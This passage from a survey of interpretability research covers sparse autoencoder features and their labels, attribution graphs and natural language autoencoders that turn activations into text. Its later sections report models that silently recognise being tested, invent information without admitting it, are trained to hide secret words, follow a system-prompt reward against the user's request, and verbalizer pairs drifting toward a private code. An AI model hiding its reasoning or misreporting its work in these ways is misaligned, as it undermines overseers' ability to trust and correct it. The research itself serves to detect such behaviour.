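2. **Artificial data.** In 600 datasets with controlled relations between concepts, the bottleneck model was less accurate when a hidden concept frustrated the known ones, and it estimated the known concepts less well too. A classifier free to use everything in the activations did equally well whether the hidden concept opposed or reinforced the known relations, so the task itself hadn't become harder.
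3. **Real data.** One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both go along with strong sentiment. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with the pattern of the wings as the frustrating concept. In both, frustration between the first two concepts fell when the researchers added the third to the list.

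The results on real data are only just significant ($p = 0.0488$ for both tasks, against the usual threshold of 0.05). More importantly, the "hidden" concepts were human ones that the researchers picked because they would be frustrating, then withheld. The experiments show that the measure can respond to a missing familiar concept, but not that it can find an alien one or that people would understand the feature it identified.

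The sarcasm result does support one claim of the relational account. "Positive" and "negative" kept their names and training labels, but the directions the model learned for them changed relative to each other once it also had to represent strength of feeling. An interpreter who checked only the names would have missed the change.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can give the systems human values. In one example, an adult and a young child are dividing juice between a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes the taller glass holds more because she doesn't yet have the concept of volume. She and the adult may both want to be fair and still disagree about which division is fair.

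An AI system can use the same word as people without sharing their concept. Rane and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. An instruction to protect wolves would mean little to such a system. They propose a practical goal of making conversation with an AI system work as well as conversation with another person. They think AI systems will need to adjust their concepts through interaction, since people constantly correct misunderstandings as they talk.

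Sharing concepts does not guarantee sharing values, since a con artist understands deception and deceives people anyway. People also probably can't always settle concepts before values. Those who disagree about whether something counts as harm often do so because their values differ, so they may have to settle the concept and the value together.

Studies comparing models' concepts with people's hardly cover the concepts that matter most here, such as fairness and consent. The THINGS dataset contains photographable objects. Xu and colleagues' surveys include abstract words, but we can't tell whether a model would divide something fairly from its ratings of how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture.

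## Features found inside trained models, and the labels given to them

Sparse autoencoders are more likely than similarity tests to reveal a distinction nobody thought to ask about, because researchers label their features only after training. How much the labels explain depends on how researchers test them and on whether the features are units the model itself uses.

### How a feature gets its label

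A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models do the labelling:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and save passages on which the feature fires, usually the ones on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask it what they have in common. Its answer is the label.
3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict on which of them the feature fires. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score.

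Much depends on which passages go into the first step. Suppose that the invented direction for lies and deceptive cadences fires on 1,000 passages in a larger collection. (These numbers are made up too.)

| How strongly the direction fires | Passages | About deception | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most strongly | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Strongly | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Moderately | 300 | 90 | 210 |
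| Weakly | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

A labeller who sees only the top 20 passages will label the direction "deception", which fits 19 of them. But that label fits only 225 of the 1,000 passages, so it leaves out more than three quarters of the direction's activity.

The test may not reveal this. Suppose it uses the top 20 passages and 20 random passages that aren't about deception and on which the direction doesn't fire. The label is then right for 39 of the 40, or 97.5 per cent. If the test instead draws five firing passages from each row of the table, the expected score falls to about 76 per cent. If it draws firing passages in proportion to how often they occur, the expected score falls to about 61 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

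Some recent protocols sample more evenly across levels of activation strength. *DECODE* (2026) takes five passages from each of four levels, but compares them with random text on which the feature is inactive. This comparison is easy because hardly any random text is about deception. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also uses four levels, and half of its non-firing passages are near misses, where the feature responds below the threshold for firing. Near misses help expose labels that are too broad.

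For some features, weak firing may be mostly noise, and a label may only have to explain the strong cases. To check this for a given feature, a researcher would have to remove its direction on passages where it fires weakly and see whether the model's output changes.

A badly built test can also give a label a high score even if the scorer ignores the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a test in which every passage where the feature fired was 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation. The scorer saw each passage with some tokens marked and had to decide whether the label described them. Answering yes whenever the ninth, or middle, token was marked gave the right answer on almost every item, without any use of the label. On ordinary passages without this flaw, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when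 it had the real label and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. Labels therefore contain information about features, but a high score shows this only if the scorer does worse without the label.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labelling pipeline. In one experiment, researchers labelled the same features five times, each time using a different random sample of ten from each feature's top 100 passages.

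### Training the same dictionary twice

Even a perfect label might describe something that another run of the same method wouldn't find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting values.

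Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one. A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it in an activation and one for reconstructing the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

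These figures are still far above chance, because two random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional activation space almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.2. The dictionaries overlap considerably, but someone who trains only one can't tell which features another would contain.

An accurate label doesn't show that a feature will appear in other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose labelled every feature in two of the dictionaries and tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72. Features shared by more dictionaries tended to score higher, but some that appeared in only one had excellent labels. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest available match in the other dictionary fired on short strings of characters inside longer, often foreign,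 words. A researcher who had trained only that other dictionary would not have found the citation feature.

Overlap was lower in dictionaries with more features, and higher after longer training and with an older type of sparse autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on the least data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on the most, and their labels sometimes scored better. So neither accurate reconstruction nor a good label is evidence that a feature would appear in another dictionary.

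### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features turned up in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The average rate of reappearance was about 75 per cent. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia, and a match required only one of a feature's two directions to agree.

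The unstable features, which reappeared at most 5 per cent of the time, contributed much less to the model's predictions. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still damaged the predictions much more. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe simpler patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the stable features' labels. GPT-5 could predict from a label alone whether a feature was stable with 88 per cent accuracy.

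This gives some support to the shared-understanding account. If the features that reappear are also the ones that matter most and are easiest to name, many of the model's robust distinctions are ones people recognise. But unstable features aren't necessarily noise. Those from different dictionaries lay in much the same part of activation space, and a classifier trained to recognise one dictionary's unstable features by their directions worked almost equally well on another's. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries often divide up the same region in different ways.

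### Features that split or come apart

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be both complete (no features missing) and atomic (no feature made of simpler ones).

Researchers tested whether a dictionary of 768 GPT-2 features was complete by adding features to it, one at a time, from a dictionary of 1,536. If an added feature repeats information already in the smaller dictionary, the reconstruction gets worse because that information is counted twice. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure", and adding such features generally improved the reconstruction.

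The features that sparse autoencoders find may not be atomic, because of how the autoencoders are trained. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training penalises using many features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

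To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. The second autoencoder expressed the directions of 49,152 features as sums of parts from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four parts for each. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

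But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the features' directions. Writing a direction as a sum of others also doesn't show that the model uses the parts separately. Testing this would take an intervention, such as removing the German part of "Einstein" and checking whether the model then answers questions about his birthplace wrongly but questions about relativity correctly. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task and are unsure whether a true set of units exists.

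### The case for stable units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that there are true units and that larger dictionaries find more of them. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms", at most $K$, from a fixed list of $M$. They prove that if the inputs combine atoms in varied enough ways, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ entries at a time. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries would need to use at least $2K$ at a time for some activations.

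In their example, a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for trees and pavements work better over enough different scenes. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms will, under further conditions, still recover the most common ones. If those conditions hold, larger dictionaries should keep many of the features of smaller ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the features common in both.

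The tests covered two embedding models, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the figure was usually near zero and never above 15 per cent.

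One feature in the smaller dictionaries resembles the invented direction for lies and cadences. It fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, but also on a sentence about Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* that didn't contain the word "transform", which suggests that it wasn't responding to spelling alone. The largest dictionary had separate features for the films, for electrical transformers and for change in general. Someone who studied only the smaller dictionaries might have mistaken the mixture for a single unfamiliar concept.

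These results conflict with the disagreement between seeds less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data and didn't set out to test seeds. They also required only one of a feature's two directions to match, and a feature in a small dictionary has many possible matches in a large one. In both studies, the features that fire most often are generally the most stable. There may well be a stable core of common features and many unstable rare ones. That would be a problem for safety researchers, because a model may rarely use the concepts that worry them most, such as sabotage.

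### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts don't fit the atomic theory's assumption that a concept is a direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use this arrangement to do arithmetic with dates.

A circle suits the task because the week repeats. Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and put day $k$ at

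$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Moving $n$ days ahead then means rotating by $n$ sevenths of a full turn. If Monday is day 0, four days after Friday is day $4 + 4 = 8$, which is one full turn plus one step, or Tuesday. If the days lay on a straight line, the model would need an extra rule to get from Sunday back to Monday.

A sparse autoencoder may represent this circle with a separate feature for each day, one of them correctly labeled "Tuesday". A list of all seven correct labels would still leave out the order of the days and the rotation that leads from one to another. The model's computation depends on those relations, so an interpreter who had only the labels couldn't explain how the model gets its answers.

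Rotating or flipping the circle of days leaves every distance unchanged, as with the circle of evenly spaced hues, so someone who saw only the geometry couldn't tell Monday from Thursday, or forwards from backwards. Researchers can, because they know which day names they typed in. This case supports the relational account's view of what the model uses, but the interpreter still relies on human words to say which day is which.

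Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder has to cover a curve with straight directions, which it can do in many ways. One dictionary might have a feature centred on each day, while another might have features that fire on overlapping pairs of days. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features, so different seeds should be expected to produce different sets. If they are right, a label for one of those features describes only part of the concept, and the seed partly determines which part.

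In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a similar curve in a model that has to break lines of text at a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters written so far on a line as a position along the curve, with individual features firing over overlapping ranges of values. People already have the concept of a character count, but the model's way of representing it was unfamiliar.

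### Features that do nothing

A stable feature with an accurate label may still play no part in the model's behaviour. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on models of artificial languages. Explicit rules generate every sentence of such a language, so the researchers knew exactly which grammatical properties to look for. They found features that matched some of these properties, but when they intervened, most features had no causal effect on the model's computation.

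A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations, including any information about the input that no later layer uses. If a feature represents such information, its label may correctly describe the text but reveal nothing about how the model works.

Menon and colleagues say it would be easy to show the same for ordinary language, and cite a restricted natural-language experiment with similar results. They also acknowledge well-known exceptions. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge makes Claude bring up the bridge, and strengthening one for Arabic in a small model makes it more likely to write Arabic. Researchers often choose such features because their effects are striking, so these successes don't show what proportion of a dictionary's features matter. Failures also need careful interpretation, because removing one feature may have little effect if another carries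 the same information.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers have more recently tried to trace how features affect one another. Barez and colleagues describe the use of replacement models for this purpose. In the version behind attribution graphs, researchers train a variant of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the network's MLP steps, using features that people can inspect. They then run one prompt and hold the attention pattern fixed. The direct influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product,

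$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly $s$ fires and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them for that prompt. If $s$ fires at 3 and the connection is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of $t$. The graph shows the largest of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

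The label "Texas" has much better support here than a list of top passages could provide. The feature receives input from "Dallas" and contributes to "Austin", and swapping it for another feature changes the answer as expected. These are relations between the model's internal states, which is the kind of evidence the relational researcher would ask for. The two accounts recommend different ways of working, but in this case the relational method confirmed her colleague's prediction of shared understanding, since ordinary human names describe every step.

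Each graph covers only one prompt and describes the replacement model, which may compute an answer differently from the original. The researchers also grouped related features by hand, using the features' labels, so a feature they couldn't name would have been harder to place and easier to leave out.

### The charge that researchers find what they look for

Pierucci and colleagues generalised this worry in September 2026. A network has an enormous space of possible representations, yet researchers keep reporting ones they already have words for, such as sentiment, refusal and deception. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien civilisations in such a large universe. They suggest that the pattern may reflect how researchers search more than what the models contain.

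Probes are biased toward human concepts because they can find only the properties people train them to read. Sparse autoencoders are biased less directly. Researchers don't specify which features they should find, but usually judge the features by whether someone can give them coherent labels. Automated labellers also write in human language and are instructed to find a common pattern, so they usually supply one. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues obtained plausible labels even for features from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The same bias could affect newer methods that translate activations into free text.

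So a long list of well-named features is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it looks, though it isn't evidence of alien concepts either. A quarter of the labels in Paulo and Belrose's test scored below 0.62. If alien concepts are common, some should be among the features with these labels. But a low score can also come from a poor choice of examples, from a mixture like the "transform" feature, or from a feature that responds to nothing in particular. Nobody has sorted the poorly labelled features by cause.

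### Counting distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber human descriptions. They count any set of activations as a property. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite space has uncountably many such sets, which means they can't all be put in a numbered list. But every description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can be listed, starting with the shortest, so most properties have no description.

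Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of possible states. With $N$ states there are $2^N$ properties. Each could be described by listing the states that have it, but nearly all of these descriptions would be too long for anyone to use.

The mathematics is correct, but it counts arbitrary sets. The same reasoning applies to a thermometer. There are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and most of them have no finite description. That doesn't mean a thermometer measures something beyond human understanding, because it doesn't respond to those sets.

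A feature that fires when a weighted sum of units passes a threshold can pick out only some of the properties those units could define. Three units that are each on or off have 8 states and therefore $2^8 = 256$ properties, of which such a feature can pick out 104. Five units have about 4.3 billion properties, of which it can pick out 94,572. Several layers together can pick out more, but they have a limited number of weights, and the gap is far greater in a large network.

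A more basic problem is that Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and a trained network is itself a finite program. Its weights and code already describe every distinction it computes, so a real model cannot use a property that has no finite description. But a person also has to be able to understand the description, and a list of 4,096 coordinates with a threshold is complete yet explains nothing to its reader. A model could well use a distinction that is easy to specify in its weights and very hard to put into words, but counting sets gives no reason to think that any model does.

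Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They say that most sets of states aren't representations, and that how a trained model's representations relate to human descriptions is an empirical question. Their argument therefore allows for alien concepts but doesn't show that any exist.

### Identifying a structure before interpreting it

Their positive proposal is more useful. They recommend looking for structures in a model without first deciding what they mean, and treating one as a candidate if it meets three conditions:

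- Researchers can find it again across a range of inputs.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Human labels for it are weak or keep changing, although the structure itself stays the same.

To test what a feature does, a researcher should compare the effect of changing it with the effect of changing a random direction by the same amount, since any large enough change will disturb a model. She should also search for candidates on one set of data and test them on another, because someone who examines thousands of features and thousands of possible effects will find some striking pairs by luck.

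Researchers could study a structure that passed even if they had no name for it. Suppose that swapping one of several apparently unrelated states for another leaves a model's later computation almost unchanged. A researcher could establish which states belong to the group and predict the effect of swapping in a new one, without knowing what the states have in common. This applies the relational account's method to structures that have no labels.

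The first and third conditions may conflict. In Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, the features that reappeared most often also had the best labels, so requiring stability will discard many of the features that are hardest to name. If an alien concept occupied a curve or a region with several dimensions, each dictionary might divide it differently, and none of the resulting features would look stable. Researchers would do better to test whether the whole curve or region reappears.

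The third condition is also the hardest to establish, because a failure to find a label may reflect the labeller's limits more than the feature itself. A musician might think of "expectation violation" after ten minutes, even if an automated labeller never would. A convincing case would need descriptions from several experts, tested at every level of activation and on near misses, and a check that a larger dictionary doesn't split the structure into familiar parts. Even then, someone might later think of the right phrase.

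Pierucci and colleagues present this as a research programme. Their examples of alien concepts are hypothetical, and nobody appears to have reported a confirmed case since.

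## Translating a model's internal states into ordinary language

A feature's label is only a few words long, and an automated labeller will supply one even for a feature that means nothing. A more demanding test is to describe a whole activation in English and then try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. States that could not be rebuilt from any English description would be good candidates for alien concepts.

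### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built this test out of two networks, both adapted from copies of the model under study. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. It works like this:

1. The verbalizer receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages describing it.
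2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces an activation of its own.
3. Training compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors.

If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

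$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}.$$

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on reconstruction, where always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The score is harder to interpret than it first appears. This looks like a direct test of whether human words can express a model's states, because only English text passes from one network to the other. A supporter of the shared-understanding account could say that English already carries most of an activation, and that it should carry more with longer training, since the score rises slowly as training continues.

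The two networks might have developed a private code, because nothing in the training objective requires the text to make sense. In some early runs it turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers began by training both networks on summaries that Claude had written, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. They then tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more. Since such claims can't all be true, the reconstructor seems to rely partly on false ones.

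A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that English covers 70 per cent of a model's concepts. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave it only the last 12 tokens of the text the model had been reading, with no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that received the activations from 12 positions. So quoting the input is enough to recover most of an activation, without describing how the model interpreted it.

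The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model, so it already has the model's concepts, and a description may only need to trigger a concept rather than explain it. Family members who say "like Aunt Rose's wedding" all remember the same event, but a stranger learns nothing from the phrase. If a model had an alien concept, a roundabout English description might similarly trigger it in the reconstructor, so a high score can't rule out alien concepts. A low score wouldn't establish one either, because the verbalizer may have trained badly or run out of space (it has about 500 tokens for each description).

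### Finding a state without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented its method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without explaining its content. Similarly, if a library shelves its books in order of arrival, a shelf mark leads you to a single book, but you can't learn from the mark what the book says. Anthropic counts a description as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it, and for that the description only has to pick out the right activation.

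In one of Šekrst and Geld's examples, a description makes two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only as much as the new words change the rebuilt activation. An intervention would distinguish the true claim from the false one, because they imply different changes in the model's behaviour.

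Similar activations usually lie close together, as books on the same subject do in a library, so a description has to be roughly true to score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Claims about general themes were right more often than names and quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. But these trends were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score improved.

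This test covered only claims about the text, which a researcher can check by reading the text. An interpreter also needs claims about what the model is doing with the text. For the invented direction that fires on lies and deceptive cadences, the description "a textbook passage about an unexpected chord" might reconstruct an activation very well without showing whether the model treats the chord like a lie.

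Checks that don't use the score provide better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". In another test, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model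 gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. After an edit that changed the reward to a penalty, it gave odd numbers much more often. (The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.)

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the confirmation came from the interventions, since any wording that led to the same activation would have scored equally well. They propose making such tests routine. A researcher would edit the part of a description about what a state does. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If the activation does change, she can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behavior matches the edited description.

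Such checks are hardest to design for the cases that worry safety researchers most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of its activations mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld observe that it would also fall if the underlying state merely tracked artificial-looking prompts. Prompts that look artificial but come from real users would help to distinguish that state from recognition of a test. The method also missed some suspicions that the model had written down. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, even descriptions of activations right beside a written suspicion didn't mention it.

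### What a model knows but doesn't report

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests with known answers. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. They had removed texts that gave the answer away. They worded each question in 32 ways and asked each version once with the text and once with only descriptions of the model's activations from four to eight places in the text. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

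So the model's activations contained information that it didn't reliably report when asked. That information could be expressed in English and involved familiar concepts, since the researchers had chosen the categories. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, gave much better answers from the text alone.

Another test gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a piece of information was missing. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen invented the information without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". When Qwen had invented nothing, only about 1 per cent of descriptions suggested that it had.

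The descriptions were less helpful about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. Another language model then judged, from a description of the activation at the last mark, whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Its accuracy improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and no change to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour and found that several ways of reading activations, including this one, did no better than reading the transcript.

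This would be expected if descriptions identify states well but explain them poorly. Another explanation, from Bazzani and Mossing, is that a model's activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. In that case, even a perfect description of the activations couldn't replace an intervention.

With longer training, scores on all the tests rose sharply at first. After that, the descriptions became less useful for working out how the model had solved a maths problem and for dating old books, even though the reconstructions kept improving. So the critics are right that rebuilding an activation and informing a reader are different goals.

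Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads activations from 28 layers instead of one and adds a summary of the activations from earlier in the text. Its training ends with a short phase in which another model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The descriptions' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and results on most of the other tests improved too. When Bazzani and Mossing used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they had become vaguer.

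### Adding and subtracting activations

The relational account suggests another test. If descriptions reflect how a model's states relate to one another, then combining states should produce a description of the combination. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the combination is

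$$h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman}).$$

They gave combinations like this to verbalizers trained only on single activations. The analogies covered subjects such as capitals, currencies and past tenses, with about 30,000 combinations for each of four open models. When the activations came from the words themselves, the verbalizers' descriptions named the missing word (here, "queen") 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

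The word "woman" might suggest "queen" without any arithmetic, so the researchers excluded every analogy in which descriptions of the third word alone mentioned the answer. In the remaining analogies, descriptions of the combination still named the answer 77 to 82 per cent of the time. Results were weaker for activations taken from later positions, especially in the three smaller models.

A verbalizer that had only memorised descriptions for separate places in activation space couldn't do this. The result supports the view that relations between states carry over into the descriptions. But people can already name relations such as "capital of", so the result doesn't show what would happen with a relation that nobody has a word for.

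Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used subtraction to compare each model with versions of it that had been given extra training to conceal one of 20 secret words. They gave an altered version and its original the same input, subtracted the original's activation from the altered version's, and described the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the versions, often from positions before the user's question, when the model had written nothing. The descriptions often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was, so their success with that word means little. Further training on six of the words helped with others in one model, raising the rate of naming the right word from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. In a second model, the rate rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

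### Words that a model is ready to say

A verbalizer is a whole language model, so its description of an activation may include inferences that the activation doesn't contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, designed to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later.

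They start by asking how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. For very small changes the answer is linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes it. They average this matrix over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

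where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of its effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and apply $W_U$, the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for tokens:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Averaging over many texts removes what is peculiar to any one of them, so a word can score highly even when the model isn't about to output it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

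The lens gives each token its own direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so mixing enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of its variance, though the fraction varies between layers.

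To test whether the model uses this part, researchers measured how much of the activation lay along "spider" and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. After the swap, the answer that fit the swapped-in concept became the model's top-ranked answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

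Most of the effect came from the J-space. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate step, without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the step in different ways. They split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part but held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the rate fell to 6 per cent.

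Variance is therefore a poor guide to importance. An autoencoder that recovers 80 per cent of an activation's variance could in principle miss the small part that the model uses for most of its unspoken reasoning.

A single swap could also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model named. Like the earlier swap of Texas for California, this supports the label by showing how the state affects the model's inferences, here several at once. The researchers ran 192 trials of this kind, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap, which is still only about half.

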